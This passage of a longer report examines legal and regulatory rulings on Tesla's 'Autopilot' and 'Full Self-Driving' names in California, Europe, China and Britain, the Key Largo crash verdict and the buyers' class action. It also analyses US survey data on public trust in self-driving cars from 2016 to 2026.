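| Lawsuit by crash victims | Did a defect in the design or warnings help cause this crash? | The defect contributed to these injuries | Damages |
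| NHTSA investigation | Does the car pose an unreasonable safety risk? | Drivers or others are at risk, whoever they are | Recall |

### Four statements on a website

The California DMV began looking into Tesla's marketing in 2021. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the agency found the company describing its systems differently to the public than to the DMV. In complaints dated July 28, 2022, the DMV accused Tesla of overstating how well its driver assistance worked, according to KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving*. The complaints put Tesla's state licences to make and sell cars at risk.

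The California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) against the sales licence lists four statements that Tesla published, mainly on its website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022:

- The name "Autopilot".
- The name "Full Self-Driving Capability".
- A sentence describing the system as "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat.
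- A description of a future journey in which the owner gets in and names a destination, or says nothing and lets the car check her calendar. The car finds its way through city streets and freeways, drops her at the entrance, parks itself and returns when she taps her phone.

The DMV argued that the two names told buyers the cars would drive themselves, which no Tesla on sale could do. It acknowledged that the website had a disclaimer saying the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous, but wrote that a disclaimer that contradicts the main claim "does not cure the violation". Consumer Reports had used similar reasoning against the small print in the Mercedes commercial.

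### Tesla's defence

Tesla relied most on its warnings. In a later court filing, the company wrote that nobody could buy or use these features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous (quoted in Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*). Tesla's manuals and screens support much of this. But the test is what buyers were likely to believe after seeing the claim and the warning together. A buyer who has read that the car needs no action from her has some reason to treat the warning as a formality.

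Tesla's lawyers also argued that "capability" referred to the future, meaning that the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates, not that they already could. This reading fits the description of the journey, which used the future tense. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that the administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence. In April 2026, Musk conceded that cars with the Hardware 3 computer could never drive unsupervised, so for millions of buyers the claim was also wrong as a forecast.

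Tesla also argued that "no reasonable person" could believe that Full Self-Driving actually meant full self-driving. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that the name was a promise about the future. If it was, Tesla expected buyers to believe that the car would one day do what the name said, and charged them thousands of dollars for it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) describes two further objections from the company. Tesla said that the DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016 and had allowed both for years. This is a fair criticism of the DMV, because people kept buying cars under those names while it waited, but it has little to do with whether the names misled them. Tesla also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech. American constitutional law doesn't protect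 misleading commercial advertising, so this argument could succeed only if the names weren't misleading.

After losing the DMV case, Tesla wrote on X that "not one single customer came forward" to report a problem, according to KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*. The law didn't require the DMV to produce a dissatisfied customer, and the judge had survey evidence, some of it from Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that the company's own polling expert found the names had at least partly confused about a third of buyers. Electrek often criticizes Tesla and gives no details of the survey questions, but a third is a large share under a test that doesn't require every buyer to be confused.

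### The judge's reasoning

Administrative law judges in California hear disputes involving state agencies and propose a decision, which the agency can adopt or change. Cox heard the Tesla case over five days in July 2025 and issued her proposed decision on November 20.

Cox distinguished between the two names. According to Electrek, she found that "Autopilot" was not "unambiguously false", but that a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car didn't need the driver's constant attention. She placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies choosing ambiguous words that mislead buyers and leave room to deny the misleading meaning. Her reasoning answers Tesla's comparison with aircraft, since a name with one accurate meaning can still mislead the many buyers who understand it differently.

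Cox was harsher about "Full Self-Driving Capability", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The Daily Dot quotes her conclusion that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that such a car could travel safely without "constant, undivided attention" from a human driver. She wrote that this belief was wrong both technologically and legally. Tesla argued that the sentence about trips requiring no action expressed a future intention, but she pointed out that it was in the present tense. She also noted wording that, like the caption on Tesla's 2016 video, suggested that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy.

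Cox proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". She answered that without the threat of suspension there was no reason to believe the company would stop misrepresenting its cars. She declined to order repayments to customers, because the case had not established how much anyone had lost and calculating it would have been impractical.

### Sixty days to change a name

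The California DMV adopted her findings on December 16, 2025, but reduced the penalty. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency would not enforce the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, and would suspend its sales licence only if the company failed to address its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days.

Tesla's factory in Fremont employs about 20,000 people and builds around half a million cars a year, so stopping production would have hurt many people who had nothing to do with the advertising. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said the agency thought the threat to sales was enough to make Tesla comply. He also spoke openly about the company's importance to the state (Stumpf, 2025, *Tesla Ordered To Rename Autopilot Or Face Sales Suspension In California*).

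The DMV required nothing more of Tesla on Full Self-Driving. *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (Roy and Kirkham, 2025) reports Gordon's explanation that Tesla had dropped "Capability" from the name and added "(Supervised)" during the proceedings.

In January 2026 Tesla ended Autopilot as a separate product across the United States and Canada, although the California DMV had authority only in that state. On February 17 the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

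Four days earlier, Tesla had sued the DMV to overturn the ruling. Tesla alleges in its complaint that the agency "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser and never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could safely drive without a human. Complying and then suing isn't necessarily contradictory, though Electrek finds it so, because a company can change its wording to keep its showrooms open while believing that the order was wrong. Tesla also has a practical reason to want the finding removed, because people suing the company over crashes or refunds can cite it.

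The judge had found "Full Self-Driving Capability" plainly false and "Autopilot" only ambiguous, but Tesla had to give up "Autopilot" and could keep "Full Self-Driving" with a qualifier. If the aim was for buyers to understand that they must watch the road, the DMV removed one misleading name and accepted another. In the British survey by Moss and colleagues, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" misled about the same number of people, although the qualifier made the worst misunderstanding rarer.

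Some observers saw political motives in the case. Musk had feuded with California's Democratic leaders and moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas in 2021, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, and a political scientist told KTVU that the dispute was good for Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom's office said the DMV had acted independently. Political motives could have influenced the timing or the publicity, but they don't change the wording on the website or the results of Tesla's own poll.

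### California's law on naming driver assistance

In 2022, while the DMV was pursuing its case, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1398, a law specifically about driver assistance that took effect in January 2023. Carmakers and dealers may not name or describe a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe that it makes the car autonomous or can do things it can't. They must also give the buyer a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limits. The notice is also required when a software update adds such a feature to a car someone already owns.

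The DMV couldn't base its accusation on this law because Tesla had published the web pages before it took effect. The agency relied instead on older rules against untrue or misleading statements in car advertising. The new law simplifies future cases because a company can no longer argue that no rule covers a product's name. But the law doesn't list forbidden words, so a regulator still has to show what a reasonable person would understand, the question that took up most of the Tesla case.

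The required notice is sensible, but safety facts don't always correct drivers' expectations. Singer and Jenness gave both groups in their driving experiment the same safety facts, and the group that had learned about "AutonoDrive" still overestimated what the car could do.

### Germany, China and Britain

In July 2020, five years before California reached a similar conclusion, a regional court in Munich barred Tesla from advertising in Germany with phrases such as "full potential for autonomous driving" and "Autopilot inclusive". An association that German businesses fund to police unfair competition had brought the case. The judges thought the phrases would lead buyers to believe that the car could drive without human intervention, which it could not do and German law did not then allow. Tesla appealed and kept using the name Autopilot in Germany, so the ruling changed what German drivers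 heard much less than the headlines suggested.

China's industry ministry restricted the advertising of driver-assistance systems after a fatal crash. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three young women. Its driver-assistance system had been on until seconds before the impact. At a meeting the following month, the ministry told carmakers not to advertise with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". It told them to use a plainer description, along the lines of "combined driver assistance", and to state the level of automation.

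This was much faster than the California case, and it applied to every carmaker. The ministry didn't have to prove that a particular company had misled a particular kind of buyer, but nobody got a hearing to argue that a term was harmless. A list of words also leaves out pictures, presenters and forecasts, which can give the same impression. In China, Tesla had already renamed Full Self-Driving "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in March 2025, and it now uses "Tesla Assisted Driving".

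Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, combines the two approaches by creating two criminal offences. Ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses one of them to sell any other vehicle commits an offence. A carmaker can check this list before it names a product. It's also an offence for a business to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself, even if it avoids the reserved words and instead uses a synonym or shows a driver asleep.

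The list of reserved terms works only if it contains the right words, so the Department for Transport commissioned the survey by Moss and colleagues. Their results suggest that, for some time, reserving "self-driving" won't be enough to show buyers which cars drive themselves, because few respondents understood the term as the law does.

### Europe's change of name

Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in the rest of Europe without a court order. In early October 2026 it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). It also updated its online owner's manuals, and TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology in the UK* reports that the change covers Britain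 too.

Tesla could release FSD in the United States without NHTSA's approval, but it needs regulators' approval in Europe. The Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026, stressing that a car with FSD Supervised "is not self-driving" and that the European version was more restrictive than the American one. Seven other EU countries then approved it too, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe*. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, and officials postponed the vote from October to December.

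Germany's vote matters in such a contest. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, wanted to legalise Tesla's system quickly but called the name "somewhat misleading", and his ministry stressed that drivers must stay attentive at all times. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, said that Tesla had offered to change the name.

| Market | Earlier name | Later wording | When | What preceded the change |
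|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Full Self-Driving Capability | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | During the DMV case | The DMV's accusations |
| China | Full Self-Driving | Intelligent Assisted Driving, now Tesla Assisted Driving | From March 2025 | Tighter official attention to driver assistance |
| United States and Canada | Autopilot | No longer a separate product | January 2026 | The DMV's threat to suspend sales |
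| European Union and Britain | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving | October 2026 | Regulators' objections before an EU vote |

European officials got a clearer name within about six months of the Dutch approval, while the DMV took more than four years to remove "Autopilot" and left "Full Self-Driving" in place. The European officials could withhold something Tesla wanted, and the company preferred changing two words to arguing about them. The Europeans' evidence that the name misled people was no stronger than the DMV's.

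### The Key Largo crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

McGee settled with the victims. Benavides's estate and Angulo took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami in the summer of 2025. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. His account describes overtrust, although he also had an interest in sharing the blame.

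The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. They also argued that Tesla's marketing helped explain McGee's mistake, telling the jury that the company had chosen the name Autopilot when competitors used more modest ones, and that Musk had said publicly that the system drove better than a person. They added that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, which the NTSB had criticised after Joshua Brown's death.

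Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame. He was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Tesla also said that no car of that time would have prevented the crash, and that he had accepted responsibility from the start. This argument about causation is serious, because a driver who presses the accelerator while looking at the floor would be dangerous in any car, and nobody can show that McGee would have left the phone where it was if Tesla had called the system something else.

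In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to Insurance Journal, they awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, plus a shared $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total, depended under Florida law on whether Tesla had shown "reckless disregard for human life", so what the company knew and said in public could matter most to that part of the verdict. Jurors don't explain their reasons, so it isn't possible to tell how much the system's name, Musk's statements or the design influenced them.

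In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla had argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, filed a brief with other groups in July asking the court to throw out the verdict. They argue that it would expand product liability by making carmakers adopt features that aren't standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The first argument has some merit, because a rule requiring every car to match the best competitor would be expensive and vague. But by the time of the Key Largo crash, Tesla had known for more than a year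 and a half that the NTSB wanted carmakers to limit where Level 2 systems work.

### Earlier verdicts for Tesla

The Key Largo verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, but two California state juries had already sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

In April of that year, a Los Angeles jury rejected the claim of Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a curb on a city street while Autopilot was on. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had made clear the car was not self-driving and the driver had to stay alert. In October, a Riverside County jury heard the case of Micah Lee, who died when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles and hit a tree. His passengers said Autopilot had steered the car off the road. The jury found, nine to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect.

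The marketing mattered less in the Lee case because it was about whether the car had malfunctioned. Hsu's case is closer to the Key Largo case, but the warnings that convinced her jury did not prevent a verdict against Tesla in Miami. This is probably partly because Hsu was a driver who had seen Tesla's warnings and could have followed them, while Benavides and Angulo were standing by the road, where no warning on McGee's screen could have helped them protect themselves. The Miami jury also had the findings from years of federal investigations into how drivers misused Autopilot.

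Tesla has avoided another jury trial since the Key Largo verdict, though a single verdict doesn't prove that juries have turned against the company. It turned down a $60 million settlement before that trial, but by February 2026 it had settled at least four more Autopilot crash suits, according to Electrek. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that it settled another in September. Settlements can get money to families sooner, but they also mean that no jury decides whether the advertising contributed to those crashes, and that much of the evidence stays out of public view.

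### The buyers' lawsuit

People who bought FSD say they paid for a car that would drive itself and didn't get one. Thomas LoSavio, the named plaintiff in their class action, accuses Tesla of false advertising, fraud and negligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025).

In 2023 a federal judge sent four buyers' claims against Tesla to private arbitration because the buyers had accepted arbitration agreements when ordering through its website. He dismissed the claims of a fifth plaintiff, who had no such agreement, because they were filed too late (Carrier Management, 2023). A lawyer for some of the plaintiffs said that Tesla did not want to defend its marketing "in public in open court" and that he was ready to file thousands of separate arbitration cases.

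In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed some of the remaining buyers to sue together. Insurance Journal reports that her California classes covered people who bought FSD between May 2017 and July 2024 and had opted out of arbitration, and people who bought it in the seven months before May 2017. She excluded buyers of Enhanced Autopilot, a cheaper package, because it didn't depend on the car eventually driving itself, so the alleged falsehood would not have mattered to their decision.

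The central claim was Tesla's, made since October 2016, that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Whether this was true does not depend on the buyer, which is a good reason to try the cases together. But some buyers may not have seen the claim before paying, and a court would gain nothing by combining the cases if it had to question thousands of people about what they had read.

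Lawyers suing a conventional carmaker can often show that buyers saw a claim by pointing to a long national advertising campaign that almost nobody could have missed. Tesla doesn't pay for that kind of advertising. According to the order, quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025), Tesla "reaches consumers directly through its website", as well as through its social media accounts, events and Musk's posts. Judge Lin reasoned that thousands of buyers had therefore probably seen the hardware claim on the website. She did not draw the same conclusion about a forecast that a Tesla would drive itself across the country.

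On October 16, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed about the hardware claim and broke up the classes. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that they found too many individual questions about what buyers had seen, because the buyers could not show that everyone in the classes had been exposed to the statement.

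The judges did not decide whether the statement was false. Their decision still protects Tesla, because lawyers rarely find it worthwhile to take a claim of a few thousand dollars on its own. The buyers' lawyers said the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances", including how important the hardware statement was to Tesla's marketing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued on the other side that overbroad class actions raise costs for businesses and consumers.

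Both positions have merit. A person could have bought a Tesla after a test drive and a friend's recommendation without ever reading the page about hardware, and she isn't legally owed a refund for a statement she didn't see. But the panel's approach rewards a company for spreading its message through many informal channels. Musk's followers, website visitors and people who heard about the hardware from an owner may all have come to believe the same thing, but none of them can easily prove that the others read the same statement.

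Electrek had expected the DMV's ruling to help the buyers because an administrative judge had found the marketing false. But the ruling couldn't settle who had visited the website, the question that decided the appeal. The DMV had to show only that the site was likely to mislead a reasonable person.

The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to take the case and clarify the standard, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Another group filed a related *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in June, citing an archived Tesla page with the heading "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars".

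Investors have been less successful, and in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit alleging that Tesla and Musk had deceived shareholders about the technology and its safety. *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* (Perera, 2025) reports that the court found that the complaint identified no false statement on which the investors could sue. Securities law sets a strict standard for what counts as a false statement and gives companies considerable room to make forecasts. A regulator can therefore find publicity unlawful as advertising to car buyers even if a court finds the same publicity lawful as information for shareholders.

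### Whether drivers understood more afterwards

No published study seems to have tested drivers before and after any of these rulings or name changes, so any claim about whether they corrected people's beliefs is still an inference.

The IIHS telephone survey gives reason to expect a modest improvement. It assigned names at random and found large differences between them, so people who first meet the system as "Tesla Assisted Driving" will probably expect less of it than people who first meet it as "Full Self-Driving". But the British respondents also misjudged plainer names, and many didn't know what a system did, so a new name can stop encouraging a false belief without teaching people what the system does.

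Owners are harder to reach, because millions of them learned about their cars under the old names. Many have probably also learned more from the car than from its advertising. At a charging station in San Jose, a Model 3 owner named Adline told KTVU that she had never thought the car could drive itself, because a driver who takes both hands off the wheel is "gonna get a strike", a reference to the lockout for inattentive drivers. Owners like her probably learned more from that safeguard than they could from any ruling about a name.

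The rulings also did not cover much of the publicity. The DMV's case concerned written marketing, mostly on a website, while Musk reaches a far larger audience on X. In August 2025, a month after the DMV's hearing, he was still posting that Teslas could drive themselves. Electrek doubts that the order will restrain him, noting that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had earlier required him to get certain posts approved in advance, with little visible effect.

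News coverage may have informed people who never saw the advertisements. A headline reporting that a judge found "Full Self-Driving" false is a clearer warning than the one in the manual. But the coverage may have reached mainly people who already distrusted Tesla, while its supporters blamed the DMV.

Researchers can now better study how the name affects drivers' understanding of the system. Since October 2026, Tesla has sold it as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. A survey could ask new owners in both places when they need to watch the road. It would need to account for the more restrictive European software, and for Americans having heard the name "Full Self-Driving" for ten years.

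## How public trust moved, 2016 to 2026

Most Americans have been afraid to ride in a self-driving car since AAA first surveyed them in early 2016. That survey found that three in four US drivers were afraid, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Finds Americans Afraid of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016). The share has since risen and fallen by as much as 15 points at a time, for reasons that are less clear than headlines made them seem.

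### What AAA asked

AAA sorts people into those who would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, those who would trust it and those who are unsure. Since 2018 it has mostly used the term "fully self-driving", but it names no company or model.

| Interviews | Sample | Afraid | Unsure | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 1,012 adults, by phone | 78% | 4% | 19% |
| December 2017 | 1,004 adults, by phone | 63% | – | – |
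| April 2018 | 1,014 adults, by phone | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| January 2019 | 1,008 adults, by phone | 71% | – | – |
| January 2020 | 1,301 adults, mostly online | about 60% | 28% | 12% |
| January 2021 | 1,010 adults, mostly online | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| January 2022 | – | 55% | about 30% | 15% |
| January 2023 | 949 drivers, mostly online | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| January 2024 | 1,010 drivers, mostly online | 66% | 25% | 9% |
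| January 2025 | 888 drivers, mostly online | 61% | 26% | 13% |

Many of these figures come from AAA publications. Others come from press reports, including Fortune (2017) and Fortune (2018) for the two 2017 surveys, Albany CEO (2021) for 2021, Kelley Blue Book for trust in 2022 and InsideEVs for 2025. The two figures marked "about" are what remains after subtracting the other answers from 100%.

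Fear was 10 points lower in AAA's 2025 survey than in 2019, but that entire drop appeared in January 2020, when AAA replaced phone interviews with a panel that mostly answers online. The share of people who were unsure rose from 7 percent in April 2018 to 28 percent in January 2020, probably because people find it easier to choose "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer. Trust was also lower in the 2020 survey, at 12 percent, so the public had hardly become more comfortable with the cars. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned that its results were not directly comparable with earlier years, and AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* advises against comparing its 2023 results with any year before 2021.

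In the online surveys, fear rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023 and has since fallen seven. It was still higher in January 2025 than in 2021 or 2022. The latest drop, from 66 to 61 percent, may be due to chance, because the combined margin of error for those two surveys is about six points.

Two larger surveys show where opinion stood in early 2026, but they asked about comfort, so their results can't extend AAA's series. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 71 percent would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, while 23 percent would be at least somewhat comfortable (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time and found that a similar share, 25 percent, were comfortable with riding alone in one.

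### The spring of 2018

In April 2018, a few weeks after the fatal Uber and Tesla crashes that March, AAA found that 73 percent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, up from 63 percent four months earlier. Both AAA and Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, linked the rise to the crashes. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports the largest rise among millennials, from 49 to 64 percent, but that figure is less precise because a single generation makes up only part of the sample of 1,000.

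A 10-point rise is too large to be chance, and its timing fits the crashes. But the comparison is less convincing because fear had not been steady beforehand. It had dropped by 15 points during 2017, and the April result put it back near its level in 2016 and early 2017. The crashes may have destroyed a new confidence in the technology, or the December survey may have caught an unusually relaxed moment that would have passed anyway. Without that survey, AAA would have reported that fear fell from 78 to 73 percent over a period that included both deaths.

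AAA also interviewed different people each time and had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the crashes, so it could not separate the crashes' effect from that of other news that winter. Other crashes did not have the same result. Joshua Brown's death while using Autopilot in 2016 was widely reported, yet in January 2017 AAA described the level of fear as unchanged from the year before.

Social media offers a closer view of the days around a crash. *Effects of the Autonomous Vehicle Crashes on Public Perception of the Technology* (Penmetsa et al., 2021) compared tweets from before and after the two March 2018 crashes and found that they became more negative. This supports the idea that the crashes affected public trust, but people who tweet about a death are not a representative sample of the public, and many of them may not have been tweeting about self-driving cars a week earlier.

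If the crashes did raise fear, the effect lasted, since 71 percent were still afraid ten months later. In the fact sheet AAA (2019) published with the results, Greg Brannon of AAA said it was "hard to say" why fear had stayed high, and suggested either the attention given to incidents or simply fear of the unknown.

### The jump in 2023 and the Cruise crash

The largest rise in fear in the series does not coincide with any single crash. *Most Americans are afraid of fully self-driving vehicles* (Fisher, 2023) quotes Brannon as saying that AAA had not expected "such a dramatic decline in trust" but that it wasn't entirely surprising, given the number of high-profile crashes caused by overreliance on current vehicle technology. Those crashes involved driver-assistance cars, so if Brannon is right, people became more afraid of fully self-driving cars because other drivers had relied too much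 on driver-assistance systems.

This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. The NTSB had been publishing findings of overreliance since 2017, yet fear was at its lowest in January 2021 and January 2022. Other events in 2022 may also have affected the answers. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October, and ChatGPT's release in November put AI on front pages two months before the interviews.

The Cruise crash in San Francisco, the most damaging episode in the history of robotaxis, came nine months after those interviews. AAA's next survey, in January 2024, found 66 percent of respondents afraid of self-driving vehicles, two points fewer than in the previous survey. Elizabeth Carey, writing for AAA's club in western and central New York, said that fear had not come down since spiking the year before. The crash may have prevented a decline, or most of the people whom such a story could frighten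 may already have been afraid.

Of the three best-known crash episodes, then, a clear rise in fear followed only the one in spring 2018.

### Drivers who answered twice

AAA's research charity runs a separate yearly survey of about 2,000 people that is better suited to tracking change because it has asked the same questions since 2019. It shows respondents a video explaining the levels of automation before asking about them, and leaves out people who say afterwards that they understand nothing or not very much. The results therefore describe drivers who know what they are being asked.

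AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that more drivers came to trust Level 2 automation to reduce the likelihood of a crash, while fewer trusted Levels 4 and 5. Comfort with fully automated taxis, buses and private cars also fell. In 2025, 81 percent of drivers were very or extremely concerned about a Level 5 car malfunctioning, compared with 47 percent for Level 2.

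316 drivers happened to answer the survey in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Each time, they chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost didn't matter. The second time, 111 chose a lower level, 74 chose a higher one, and 131 chose the same one. Most of those who first chose Level 4 or 5 moved down, usually to Level 2 or 3, and about half of those who first chose Level 0 or 1 moved up.

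Thirty-seven more people moved down than up, which is evidence that individual drivers became more cautious. Some people would have moved down even if nobody's real opinion had changed, because a person who picks the top level can only move down, but about as many should then have moved up. The Foundation notes that the 316 are not necessarily representative, and with about five years between answers, the data can't connect a change of mind to any particular crash. That would require a panel that happened to answer shortly before a crash and answered again soon after it.

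### Why one company's crash counts against another

Researchers use the term "spillover" for cases where one company's failure lowers trust in other companies. Brannon's explanation for 2023 depends on spillover, as does the AAA Foundation's suggestion that news of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through active police scenes has made drivers doubt automated driving in general.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from outside transport. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung had people read about mistakes in government services, such as a wrongly decided benefit, and varied whether a person or an algorithm had made them. People were more inclined to expect the same mistake from another algorithm elsewhere after reading about an algorithm's mistake than to expect it from another person after reading about a person's. They seemed to treat algorithms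 as members of one group and officials as individuals.

Judging other self-driving cars by one car's failure is partly sensible. You can't learn much about the next driver from one drunk driver, but every car in a fleet runs the same software. The fault that led a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian was also in the company's other cars. It makes much less sense to distrust Waymo over a fault in Cruise's software, since Waymo's engineers wrote their own, and even less to distrust either company because a Tesla owner was distracted.

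People also forgive machines less easily. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes experiments in which participants could stake their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief is out of date for robotaxis, since a company can correct an error in every car at once. The correction doesn't always work, though, as Waymo's repeated drives into freeway work zones show.

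Another reason is that people compare self-driving cars with their own driving, so a car that is safer than the average driver has little appeal to people who think they are too. Fortune (2018) reported that 73 percent of AAA's respondents thought they drove better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, found that this belief, together with a dislike of relying on algorithms, led people to demand extremely high safety before they would use a self-driving car.

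However, people don't always judge machines more harshly than humans. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. The paper's title, *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, states the main result. If only one had erred, people mostly blamed that one. The Key Largo jury similarly put most of the blame on the driver. So spillover can't come simply from people blaming the machine for every crash. They may hold the driver responsible and still not want to be in such a car.

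### Riders and everyone else

The biggest differences in opinion are between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of riders said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala found that 72 percent of riders were comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of non-riders, and called experience the strongest predictor of comfort.

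But riders differ from other people even before their first ride. In the same survey, 18 percent of those with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3 percent of those with some college or an associate degree. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 64, and men more than twice as likely as women. These groups are also the most comfortable with the idea of driverless cars. Someone terrified of the cars doesn't order one, so some of the gap must have existed already. A fair test would offer free rides to people chosen at random and compare them with others who got no offer.

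Seven percent of adults have ridden in a self-driving vehicle, and they are 51 points more comfortable with the technology than the rest. Even if riding caused that whole gap, it would have raised the national figure by less than four points so far.

Riding doesn't change every opinion. Three in four people told Batur and Pendyala that they wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and riders were as likely to want this as anyone else. AAA had found much the same in 2020, when 72 percent said they would feel safer if they could take control and 69 percent if there was a human backup driver. Uber's car in Tempe had a backup driver, but that safeguard failed in the crash that worried people.

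In San Francisco, polls of voters by GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for driverless taxis grew from under half in September 2023 to about two-thirds in July 2025, even though the Cruise crash happened between the two polls. By the second poll, residents were seeing Waymo's cars every day, and Cruise's departure may have removed the most disliked cars from the streets. The polls don't measure willingness to ride, since voters can support a service they would never use themselves.

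Public opinion in Los Angeles looks more like that in the rest of the country. A University of Southern California survey of 1,280 county residents, taken between February and May 2026, found that only 5 percent had recently used a driverless service and that most doubted its safety (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Living near robotaxis evidently isn't enough to build trust in them. In Texas, where both Waymo and Tesla operate, Ardary (2026) reported a poll in which people supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

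YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' general impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, even as more of them would consider using it. One likely reason is that Waymo expanded to new cities, where people could seriously consider a ride for the first time, while people everywhere read about its mistakes.

There is a similar gap between drivers whose cars have driver-assistance features and drivers whose cars don't. AAA (2017) reported that drivers who had features such as lane keeping were 75 percent more likely to trust them than drivers who did not, and Insurance Journal reported a figure of 68 percent for 2019. These are relative differences, so 75 percent more could mean that 35 percent of owners trusted the features against 20 percent of other drivers, or 70 percent against 40. Owners had also usually chosen to buy the features, so they may have trusted them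 already.

In 2017 Brannon expected this kind of experience to gradually ease the fear of self-driving cars. The AAA Foundation's later results don't support that prediction. From 2019 to 2025, Level 2 systems became common in new cars and trust in them grew, but trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

### How overtrust and distrust coexist

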